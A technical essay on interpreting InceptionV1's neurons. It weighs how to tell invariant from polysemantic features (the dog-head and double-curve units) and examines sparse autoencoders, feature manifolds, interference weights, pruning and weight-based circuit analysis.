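The glossary of "Zoom In" defines a pure feature as one that responds to "only a single latent variable". A latent variable is a fact about the scene that has to be inferred from the pixels, such as whether it contains a dog. A polysemantic feature responds to "multiple unrelated latent variables". The glossary counts polysemantic features as one kind of "multifaceted" feature, which responds to "multiple different cases". It also describes "real" multifaceted features and gives the pose-invariant dog head as an example.

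Both neurons are therefore multifaceted, and they differ only in whether the cases they respond to are unrelated. Counting latent variables doesn't distinguish them, because the same scenes can be described with different lists of variables. The invariant neuron responds to one variable if the list is "a dog's head is present" and "it faces left", but to two if the list is "a left-facing head is present" and "a right-facing head is present". The glossary gives no rule for deciding which list is right for a given network.

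### Tests that look at the inputs

One test is whether a person can name what the inputs share, but a person may miss it. Unit 406 of mixed4a looks like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responds at two other angles. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found that the photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. They now regard the unit as a detector for tilted circles and call it a good example of how interpretation "can be subjective".

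It is just as easy to imagine that a neuron detects a common factor when it doesn't. A cat's face and the front of a car, for example, both have a pair of round, shiny things side by side. The feature visualizations of 4e:55 were evidence against this explanation of its responses, but they show only what activates the neuron most strongly.

Agreeing on the meaning doesn't settle whether a neuron is invariant or polysemantic either. Unit 379 of mixed3b, a curve detector, is one of the most thoroughly studied neurons in the network. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The images he labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its expected activation. The team attributes the rest to labelling errors and noise, and found subtle curves in many images he had labelled as unrelated. They conclude that any second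 function would have to be rare. That took months of work on one small family of neurons, and no one has published anything similar for the dog-head neuron.

Mutual inhibition is a second possible sign of an invariant neuron, since the left and right heads in the dog-head circuit inhibit each other as alternatives. But some unions don't need it. The paired Gabor filters behind the complex Gabor units can't both be active, so neither has to inhibit the other. Inhibition is also expected between unrelated features that share neurons, because a later neuron has to subtract the interference. This is why the readout of a dog feature had negative weights in the example with four dog neurons and one car. Evidence for a car is also evidence against a dog, so a good classifier will have negative weights between them whether or not they share neurons.

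How often the inputs are active together can't distinguish an invariant neuron from a polysemantic one, because both arrangements rely on the inputs rarely co-occurring. Left- and right-facing heads rarely occupy the same position in a photograph. The same is true of cars and dogs, and Olah and colleagues name this as the condition for storing them together safely. It might be more useful to test whether the cases are interchangeable. Mirroring a photograph of a husky leaves its ImageNet label unchanged, while replacing the husky with a van changes it. But interchangeability depends on the task. A network that had to report which way each dog was facing would need to distinguish left-facing heads from right-facing ones.

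### How later layers use the neuron

One of Olah and colleagues' seven arguments that curve detectors really detect curves is based on how later neurons use them. These later neurons, which they call clients, detect circles, spirals and other things that involve curves. One would expect the clients of an invariant neuron to use its output as a single variable, whereas the clients of a polysemantic neuron need input from other neurons to distinguish the cases.

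In a post from the AI company Conjecture, Black, Sharkey and colleagues describe how such help could work. Neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A car neuron can take input from both and respond only when both are active. With illustrative weights of 1 and a constant of −1.5, it behaves as follows.

| Picture contains | A | B | Car neuron |
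|---|---|---|---|
| cat ear | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dog nose | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| car wheel | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| cat ear and dog nose | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The car neuron detects wheels using two neurons, A and B, neither of which responds only to wheels. It is wrong whenever one of A's other features coincides with one of B's, such as a cat's ear with a dog's nose or a clock face with a dumbbell.

Neuron A sends a single number to each client at each position, and the weights on that number are the same whether a cat or a car produced it. If a client responds differently to the two, the difference must come from its other inputs. A single outgoing weight can't show this, but removing the neuron's activity can. Setting an invariant dog-head neuron to zero should change its clients by similar amounts for left-facing and right-facing heads. Setting a dog-and-car neuron to zero on a photograph of a car should hardly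 change the dog clients, because other neurons already hold them below zero.

This is the best of the tests because it depends on the network and not on our vocabulary, but it can mislead in both directions. A client that detects left-facing dogs may combine the invariant head neuron with a neuron for direction, which would make the head neuron look polysemantic. A client that detects, say, street scenes could sensibly treat "dog or car" as one variable, which would make a polysemantic neuron look invariant. The result can therefore differ between clients.

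Black and colleagues propose comparing how the later layers as a whole respond to an activation, instead of looking at one later neuron at a time. For any fixed pattern of later ReLUs being on or off, those layers apply one linear function plus a constant. Each pattern corresponds to a region of activation space, called a polytope, and neighbouring regions mostly apply similar functions. They suggest that a feature is a group of nearby regions that transform activations alike. By this standard, two cases are one feature to the extent that they switch the same later neurons on and off. When they clustered activations from a middle layer of InceptionV1, they judged by inspection that most clusters had one meaning, and some corresponded to particular kinds of animal. They don't report the comparison for the dog heads.

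### The double curve neuron

The disputed case in InceptionV1 is unit 359 of mixed3b, a "double curve" detector that responds to curves in two very different orientations. Its inputs share a meaning, since both are curves. But it is odd for a neuron to detect just those two orientations, and an orientation-invariant neuron should respond to every orientation.

The ten curve detectors of mixed3b together cover the circle of orientations, except for two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Cammarata and colleagues write that double curve detectors "help fill in the gaps". If that is their purpose, the arrangement resembles superposition, because each missing orientation shares a neuron with another. A later neuron can distinguish the two using the ordinary curve detectors on either side of each gap, which respond weakly to a curve that falls between them.

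In 2024, Gorton tested the suspicion with sparse autoencoders. She trained each on about 5 billion samples of activations from ImageNet photographs, taking ten positions per image and favouring those with strong activations. For mixed3b she used only the 5×5 branch, where curve detectors are concentrated, with eight learned features per neuron. That branch has 96 neurons in the published design, which would give 768 features.

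Gorton's autoencoder split unit 359 into two single-curve features, one per orientation, and a leftover double-curve feature. She suspected that the leftover was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with higher sparsity penalties. The maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, while those of the single-curve features rose.

She also drew artificial curves at many orientations and recorded each feature's response. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations that no single neuron specialised in. This fits the idea that the network represents those orientations across several neurons, including unit 359.

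Gorton trained the original autoencoder on the 5×5 branch alone because she expected each feature to stay within one branch of the layer. An appendix added after the first version corrects this assumption. When she trained on all of mixed3b, many features were spread over several branches, and even the most concentrated one had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5×5 branch. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the problem is smaller for unit 359, but the original autoencoder could not capture any part of a curve feature that lies in another branch.

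### Why a sparsity penalty can split a true union

The penalty would favour splitting the double feature even if unit 359 were a real union, so the double feature's disappearance doesn't show that the unit holds two features. Suppose that a curve at one orientation produces the activations (1, *s*, 0) and a curve at the other produces (1, 0, *s*), where the first entry is the shared neuron and the other two are neurons that each respond slightly to one orientation. An autoencoder can reproduce both patterns exactly in two ways, which differ in the total activity that the penalty acts on.

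| Learned directions, each of length 1 | Total activity per curve | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.3 | *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one shared, plus one for each other neuron | 1 + *s* | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| one per orientation | √(1 + *s*²) | 1.005 | 1.04 | 1.12 |

The split gives a lower loss whenever *s* is above zero, and the advantage grows with the penalty. The calculation doesn't depend on what the two cases are. If the first entry is the invariant dog-head neuron and the others are any neurons in the same layer that still respond more to one direction than to the other, the penalty also splits dog heads into left and right. The two patterns are identical only if *s* is exactly zero, and then no autoencoder can separate them.

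Gorton's result shows that mixed3b carries information about which of the two curves is present, beyond what unit 359 carries. It doesn't show whether later layers use that information. But autoencoders sometimes represent a union as a single feature, such as the animal-face feature Bozoukov found in mixed4c.

A related problem is feature absorption. Suppose an autoencoder has one direction for dog heads in general and another for left-facing dog heads. It can reduce its total activation by adding the general direction to the left-facing one and leaving the general feature at zero for left-facing heads. A researcher would then find a "dog head" feature with an unexplained exception, although the network may have no such exception.

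Splitting can also go on for a long time when the cases form a continuous family, which researchers call a feature manifold. Orientation is an example, since it runs round a circle without natural breaks. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders on points from a circle. Although a circle has only one variable, the autoencoders covered it with more and more features, each active on a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens. The loss fell because each extra direction slightly reduces the total activity needed to reproduce points that lie between directions. With *n* directions spaced evenly round the circle, a point midway between two neighbours takes a total activity of 1/cos(180°/*n*), which is 1.41 for four directions, 1.08 for eight and 1.01 for 24.

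Michaud and colleagues were concerned that a large autoencoder may use its features to divide up a common manifold and never learn rarer features. In one simulation, where one very common manifold competed with ordinary features, an autoencoder with 100 million learned features discovered only 3 million of the features in the data. When the distance from the centre also varied, however, the autoencoders stopped dividing the manifold early. Michaud and colleagues don't know which situation real networks resemble. Curve detectors do vary in how strongly they activate, for instance with the sharpness of the curve, so perhaps they are divided less. Until someone settles this, we have to assume that the number of curve features an autoencoder finds depends partly on its size and penalty.

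### Curves as one continuous feature

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that the curve neurons and Gorton's curve features are both fragments of a single feature. Their method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its basic unit is a block of several directions. The sparsity constraint limits how many blocks are active but does not restrict the directions within a block. The length of a block's output indicates how strongly a feature is present, and the output's position within the block indicates which version of the feature it is.

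Fel and colleagues gave each block 16 dimensions and found one in InceptionV1 that stayed active for curves at every orientation. They then rotated an artificial curve through a full turn and split the block's output into harmonics, components that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the output's variation. The second harmonic doesn't change when a curve turns by 180°, and they propose that curve neurons whose responses repeat every 180° are responding to it.

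If we leave out the constant term, a neuron that combines the first two harmonics of orientation θ would respond as ReLU(*c*₁ cos θ + *c*₂ cos 2θ).

| *c*₁, *c*₂ | θ = 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a single curve detector |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | a double curve detector |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | a curve detector with a faint second response |

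The last row matches a 2020 observation by Cammarata and colleagues that curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves 180° from the preferred one, responses they called echoes. On the harmonic account, echoes and double curves are mixtures of the same components, so a double curve detector's two peaks don't make it polysemantic.

Unit 359 fits the second harmonic only if its two curve orientations are exactly opposite, and Gorton describes them only as very different. Her labels for the single features, "left" and "right", suggest opposite curves but don't establish it. The block's size is also a reason for some caution, since 16 dimensions can hold many separate curve directions as easily as one continuous family. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that enough harmonics can describe any closed path, so they compared their result with a random baseline.

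Rotating the images provides another check. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) took 16 rotations of each image and their mirror images, then trained an autoencoder-like network to predict mixed3b's activations for all 32 versions from the activations for the original alone. This shows how each learned feature's pattern changes as the image turns. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature matched itself after half a turn, because a straight line turned by 180° is the same line. A neuron that responds the same way to a curve and to that curve turned by 180° has the same half-turn symmetry as a line detector. It would be a union over which way the curve bulges, much as complex Gabor units are a union over which side is dark. Gorton doesn't report this check for unit 359.

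Fel and colleagues also propose choosing the description that takes fewer bits to transmit the activations. Grouping directions into blocks saves bits partly because there are fewer active units to identify. Identifying 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block has four directions, identifying all 40 active directions separately out of 4,000 takes about 319 bits. On DINOv3, a much newer vision model, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, and the best blocks had two to four dimensions.

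The description-length criterion works less well for a union of two cases. If dog heads appear on a share *p* of inputs, half of them facing each way, an efficient code needs log₂(1/*p*) bits to signal a head and one more for its direction. Two separate features, each with a rate of *p*/2, need the same total, log₂(2/*p*) bits per head. Description length can show that 24 slices of a circle are wasteful, but it gives no reason to prefer one dog head with a direction over two kinds of dog head, or the reverse.

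### Polysemanticity without superposition

Distinguishing polysemanticity from superposition makes the dispute over unit 359 easier to follow. Polysemanticity is observed in a single neuron, while superposition, in the 2022 sense, is a claim about how many features a whole layer holds. Superposition in a layer of neurons implies that some of them are polysemantic, because if every neuron responded to only one feature, the layer could hold no more features than neurons.

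The reverse doesn't follow. Besides the chance overlaps of incidental polysemanticity, some computations require mixed neurons even when there is plenty of room. One way to multiply two numbers uses the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2$$

with one neuron for each square. Both neurons respond to *x* alone and to *y* alone, so a researcher who tested them with one input at a time would call them polysemantic. But there are two features and two neurons, and nothing is in superposition. Someone who took the sum and the difference as the features would call both neurons pure.

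The same choice of features determines whether the curve detectors are in superposition. Each harmonic occupies a plane, so the first three take up six dimensions. If an autoencoder divides the circle into 24 curve features, those features largely share six dimensions, which is superposition by the 2022 definition. If orientation is one continuous feature that needs six dimensions, there is no superposition among the curves. The activations are the same either way, so any count of the features in mixed3b or mixed4d depends on which unions are treated as one feature.

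### One feature or several

An experiment could decide whether a neuron is invariant or polysemantic by removing the information that separates its cases and keeping what they share. For unit 359, one would draw curves at its two preferred orientations, matched in radius and contrast, and record mixed3b's activations for each. One would then replace the two values for each of the layer's other neurons with their average and run the later layers on the result. If the later neurons respond much as before, they use the double curve as one variable. If they no longer distinguish the curves, and the network makes more errors on photographs where the distinction matters, they use two variables.

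The choice of stimulus matters because position can help separate the two orientations. Suppose they are opposite, like a pair of brackets. A circle has a left bracket on its left and a right bracket on its right, and an hourglass has them reversed. Unit 359 would respond on both sides of either shape, so it would send a circle detector the same input for both. Only the single-curve neurons could distinguish the shapes, and averaging them should make the circle detector respond to hourglasses. A boundary detector, which responds largely regardless of which side an object is on, might not change at all. In that case mixed3b would contain both a union and its separate cases, used by different downstream units, and it would be a mistake to insist on one answer for the neuron.

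An experimenter could calibrate the method on two neurons, the pose-invariant dog head detector and a neuron that responds to both cars and dogs. For the first, averaging the rest of the layer over photographs and their mirror images, after aligning the heads, should barely change the breed detectors. For the second, averaging over cars and dogs should make later dog detectors respond to cars. If the method can't distinguish these two neurons, its result for unit 359 would mean little.

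## Whether weights between neurons can establish either pattern

The tests proposed for the dog-head and double-curve neurons change activations and record the effects on later layers. Olah and colleagues instead based their 2020 argument mostly on the weights, and researchers still disagree about how much a diagram of weights can prove.

### Editing the weights

Olah and colleagues answer the complaint that reading weights is too qualitative for science by arguing that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change. They accept that such claims cover much less than claims about the whole network.

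The dog-head circuit gives at least three predictions:

- With the grid from the left-facing head detector set to zero, the invariant neuron should stop responding to left-facing heads and respond to right-facing ones as before.
- With the two grids swapped, its strongest response should move from the snout towards the back of the head, because each grid would extend the wrong way.
- Without the negative weights between the two pathways, it should respond more strongly to a head that activates both.

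If most of the neuron's input arrives through the direct pathways that bypass left and right, all three edits will change little.

Olah and colleagues promised a future article that would analyse the circuit in depth and test their theory by editing the weights. It never appeared in the Circuits thread, and none of the nine articles Distill lists there is about dog heads. Olah moved on to language models. According to the home page of his team's next series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, the original thread ran from March 2020 to April 2021 and Distill is on hiatus.

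The most thorough published test of this kind is the hand-built version of the curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (2021), by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, reports that it responded much like the original to drawn curves of many radii and orientations. In the earlier *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues chose to study curves partly because artificial curves are easy to generate, and partly because the neurons are so close to the image that one can follow every path back to it. Neither reason applies to dog heads. The nearest thing to a published intervention on the dog-head circuit is Olah's one-line remark about removing a detector.

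### Labels that rest on pictures

Editing the weights from a supposed wheel detector tests a claim about wheels only if that neuron detects wheels. For neurons this deep in the network, the evidence for such a label is mainly feature visualizations and photographs.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that feature visualizations can be made to mislead. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 whose final unit *A* responds to feathers in photographs but produces a visualization of a donut. The circuit uses an existing feather unit *F*, an existing donut unit *D*, and a classifier *E* that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture. With a large constant *k*, its wiring amounts to

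$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big)$$

The first term is zero for a photograph, so *A* = *F*, and the second is zero during feature visualization, so *A* = *D*. Giving every unit in the last layer a false feature visualization in this way lowered the network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

The fooling circuit is itself a union over cases, with mutually exclusive branches for photographs and synthetic pictures. In this example, anyone who examined the weights into *A* would find both branches, which the picture does not show.

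Olah and colleagues studied an InceptionV1 that nobody had tampered with, so a second experiment, on the unmodified network, matters more here. Geirhos and colleagues generated pictures for the class units of the last layer, passed them through the network and compared the activations in each layer with those for photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. A generated picture that strongly excites the "cat" unit therefore does so through different activations in those layers than a photograph of a cat.

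They chose the last layer because its units have known meanings. A picture made for a wheel detector in mixed4b passes through far fewer layers, so the result applies to it only by analogy.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing where a function is highest and lowest guarantees almost nothing about its other values. Someone with only that information can't be sure of predicting those values better than by guessing the midpoint every time, even if they know the function is piecewise linear, as a ReLU network is. This is a worst case, and trained neurons may be more predictable. They recommend using feature visualization to explore rather than to confirm, and always together with other evidence.

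Olah and colleagues had already done the latter in 2020. Feature visualization is the first of their seven arguments about curve detectors, and three of the others use circuits. For high-level neurons such as the dog head detector, they concede that several of the other methods take a lot of effort, and they recommend the circuit arguments, which remain easy to apply. But those arguments depend on the labels of neighbouring neurons, which themselves come from visualizations and photographs.

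This circularity does not necessarily undermine the argument. If the labels "wheel" and "window" were wrong, it would be a strange coincidence for the "wheel" neuron to have its positive weights at the bottom of a car neuron's input window and the "window" neuron to have its at the top. The pattern is weaker evidence for the labels, however, if researchers looked through many grids of weights to find it.

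### Small weights and chosen examples

There are 32,768 grids of weights between mixed4b and the 5×5 branch of mixed4c. If one in a thousand looked meaningful by chance, there would be about 33 to choose from. Olah and colleagues give one worked example of each pattern. One example is enough to show that a network can form the pattern, but not that the pattern is common enough to be called a motif. No one seems to have published a count since.

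The diagrams also leave out most of the weights. Even for curve detectors, Olah and colleagues acknowledge many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. Small weights can have a large combined effect. Suppose each of the three inputs shown for the car neuron adds 1 to its total, while each of the other 509 adds an independent random amount with a typical size of 0.05. The sum of those 509 amounts has a typical size of 0.05 × √509, or about 1.1, which is more than any one of the three main inputs contributes.

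### One weight, twenty-five connections

The car circuit raises a more basic problem for the method that found it, since it leads into mixed neurons, and one weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 connections. Let the earlier neuron carry feature *k* with strength *e_k*, and let later layers use the second neuron with weight *r_l* when they read out feature *l*. A weight *w* between the neurons then adds

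$$V_{kl} = r_l\, w\, e_k$$

to the connection from feature *k* to feature *l*. There are 25 such products and only one *w*. Changing *w* to improve one connection changes the other 24 in proportion, and the true connection between two features is the sum of such terms over every pair of neurons.

Unit 447 has one meaning, so its weight to a dog detector that also carries the car feature stands for only two connections, from car to car and from car to dog. Counting connections is harder one layer later, where the input unit itself carries two features. If unit 277 carries its dog feature with strength 1 and the car feature with strength 0.2, a weight of 0.5 from it to a dog neuron in mixed4e connects dog to dog with strength 0.5 and car to dog with strength 0.1. The second connection is an error that other weights have to cancel, and nothing in the grid distinguishes it from the first.

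This may explain why the 2020 article shows weights carrying the car feature into the dog detectors but none that recover it from them. The weights into the dog detectors are easy to interpret because they start from a pure neuron, but every weight out of them starts from a mixed one. Elhage and colleagues made a similar point in 2022 when they attributed the success of the original circuit work to the purity of its neurons. If features are often spread across neurons, researchers can follow few circuits from neuron to neuron, and some weights in the dog-head diagram may partly serve other features.

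### Weights that serve no purpose

Replacing neurons with the correct features doesn't fully solve this. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out that when two layers hold features in superposition, the weights between the features are in superposition too. Some of those weights are by-products of the compression, which they call interference weights. They describe these as real connections that don't help the network and may make it worse.

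The toy network of 2022 that stored five features as a pentagon had to copy each feature, so the ideal weights between inputs and outputs are five ones and twenty zeros. The actual weights are the dot products of the feature directions. Each feature has a weight of 1 to itself, 0.31 to its two neighbours and −0.81 to the two features opposite. A researcher who knew all five features and read off these weights might conclude that each one excites two others and strongly inhibits another two, but none of the twenty weights between different features helps the network copy them. If two opposite features were views of a dog's head, the −0.81 between them would look like mutual inhibition.

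Training can't remove such weights while all the features stay represented. If *n* feature directions of length 1 share *m* dimensions, then

$$\sum_{i \ne j} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n^2}{m} - n$$

One of the networks in the 2025 note has 100 features in 20 dimensions. If it represented all of them at full length, the squared interference weights would sum to at least 400 over 9,900 pairs, so their root mean square would be at least a fifth the size of a real weight.

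Olah, Turner and Conerly consider defining an interference weight either as the difference between the actual weight and the one a network without superposition would have, or as a weight whose removal doesn't raise the loss. They trained the same toy network from two random starts. The real weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder example, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring the small weights would not have separated them. They describe the note as informal and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

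InceptionV1's 1×1 bottlenecks are a compression of this kind, so some entries in the published grids may be by-products of weights used for other features. For example, a large weight from unit 447 to a dog detector might not help the network recognize cars.

### Circuits cut out of convolutional networks

Pruning avoids choosing connections by eye. In 2022, Hamblin and colleagues pruned the 12,864 grids preceding one unit of AlexNet to 13 while keeping the unit's activations highly correlated with the originals. The remaining circuit appears to detect mainly a magenta dot at the middle right, although the unit's feature visualization suggests something much more complex.

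Hamblin and colleagues also used pruning to test a polysemantic neuron in a version of AlexNet trained towards sparse weights. The neuron responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If a hidden common factor drives both responses, the connections that preserve one should preserve the other. The researchers pruned once for each kind of image, and each resulting circuit lost its response to the other kind well before its response to its own. The two circuits shared their first-layer connections and diverged after that. When the researchers instead split the same images at random into two halves and pruned for each half, the two circuits were nearly identical.

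They also pruned a detector for concentric circles separately for arcs at two rotations, and the two circuits shared less than a tenth of their connections. The arcs are parts of one shape, so separate circuits show that a neuron computes its responses separately, but not that the responses are unrelated. The method could still distinguish the dog-head circuit from a jumble detector. Pruning for photographs of left-facing dogs should leave a circuit that fails on right-facing ones if the neuron has two pathways, but works on both if it detects a jumble.

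Later work in vision has concentrated on automation and on larger units of behaviour. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* extracts a circuit for each output category and measures how well it can replace the original output unit. A median of 5.0% of connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's score. At the best level of pruning, which left a median of 13.3% of connections, the circuits reached 188%. The researchers suggest that the full network needs inhibition to manage pathways that interfere with each other. The overlap between two categories' circuits ranged from under 1% to over 99%. Andrade (2025) describes a version that adjusts only the output unit's constant after pruning, and reports an average accuracy of 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the unpruned network.

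These circuits are too large to read as diagrams, and finding them reveals little about how their parts connect. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, 2025) automatically links neurons across layers using two connection scores, and finds a separate circuit for each concept in an image. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, 2026) reports that earlier circuit methods in vision mostly identify important neurons or features without modelling the connections between them. It instead searches for the important connections in vision transformers, a newer kind of image model. A union over cases is a pattern of connections, so a list of important neurons can't show one.

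### Features, components and sparse weights

Most attempts to read weights since 2025 have concerned language models, and they replace the neuron-to-neuron grid in three ways.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study weights between learned features in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, replaced its neurons with 4,096 learned features, and multiplied out every path between tokens (fragments of text), features and outputs. This gave about 331 million weights. They measured a weight's effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the model's output, and its helpfulness, meaning how much the loss rises without it.

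The largest direct weight from the fragment "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. Elsewhere, the largest weights were the useful ones. For example, one feature for Chinese text had its strongest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

Pruning the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of 3.33, and pruning 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The remaining weights were still dense. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights helped on average, and preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, nearly three times the size of the original model.

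Weights can also mislead when a second path cancels their effect. A feature that fires on line breaks in computer code had its largest positive weights from positions in the text, but a second path through the attention layer nearly cancelled their signal. The dog-head circuit also has more than one path into the final neuron, and the published grids cover only one.

Turner and colleagues don't report a union over cases, so the closest match to one between learned features is still the link from left- and right-facing animals to animal faces that Bozoukov traced in InceptionV1. Turner and colleagues did find spreading, but as a source of noise, because compression into 256 shared dimensions produced weights like the one to "utions".

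A second approach decomposes the weights. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, as Turner and colleagues describe it, splits a network's parameters into components that add up to the original, keeping each component as simple as possible and only a few active on any input. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition uses the simplest kind of component, one pattern of inputs multiplied by one pattern of outputs, and researchers have extended it to small transformers including GPT-2. Between the 512 channels of mixed4c and the 528 of mixed4d, such a component has 1,040 numbers at each offset, compared with 270,336 in the full weights. If the car circuit is real, one component might take the car neuron as its input and have all the dog detectors as its outputs. The spreading would then appear as one component rather than many small grids.

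Decomposition can also merge computations that a reader would want to keep separate. Olah, Turner and Conerly give the example of a network that has to double two features that share one dimension with opposite signs. A single weight of 2 doubles both, so the two computations become one component.

The third approach changes how the model is trained. Gao and colleagues trained transformers with most weights held at zero, then pruned them to find a circuit for each task. Sparser weights made the circuits easier to interpret but the models less capable, though making the models larger improved this trade-off. If only 1% of the inputs to a neuron like the car detector had non-zero weights, about five of the 512 would remain, and a diagram could show them all. But Drori replicated the setup and found that small, interpretable circuits can still misrepresent what the model computes.

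Training a network to use few weights would also bias the search against finding superposition. A union over two cases needs only two connections into the final neuron, while spreading a car feature over many dog detectors needs a connection to each detector and more to recover the feature later. Failing to find superposition in a sparse network would therefore be little evidence about InceptionV1.

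### Scoring the weights of InceptionV1

Measuring helpfulness would settle most of the dispute, because it doesn't depend on how a grid looks. An experimenter would delete unit 447's 528 connections to mixed4d one at a time and record how the loss changes on photographs of vehicles, of dogs and of everything else. Each deletion requires recomputing only mixed4d and the layers after it, so with ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs the experiment would take about 26 million partial passes through the network.

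Deleting a single connection may change little if the car signal takes many routes, so the experimenter should also delete all the connections to dog detectors together and compare the result with deleting equally large connections to other neurons. If the network uses the car signal spread across the dog detectors, deleting the connections to them should raise the loss on vehicles more than deleting the others. If the weights are interference, deleting them should leave the loss unchanged or lower it. The retraining experiment described earlier would still be needed to show whether the sharing saves a neuron.

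For the dog heads, the same procedure applies to the grids of weights into the invariant neuron, with photographs sorted by the direction the dog faces. Each grid should help on photographs of its own direction and have little effect on the others, and the negative weights between the pathways should help on both.

To find out whether either pattern is common, one would draw neurons at random and write down the criteria for each pattern before looking at any weights. With 300 neurons, a pattern found in 10% of them would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. The weights that read the car back out start from mixed neurons, so there one would have to score connections between learned features. With 16 learned directions per neuron, as in Bozoukov's autoencoders, there are about 112 million pairs between mixed4d and mixed4e. Turner and colleagues had three times as many pairs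 in their language model and estimated helpfulness from a sample of 7,765.
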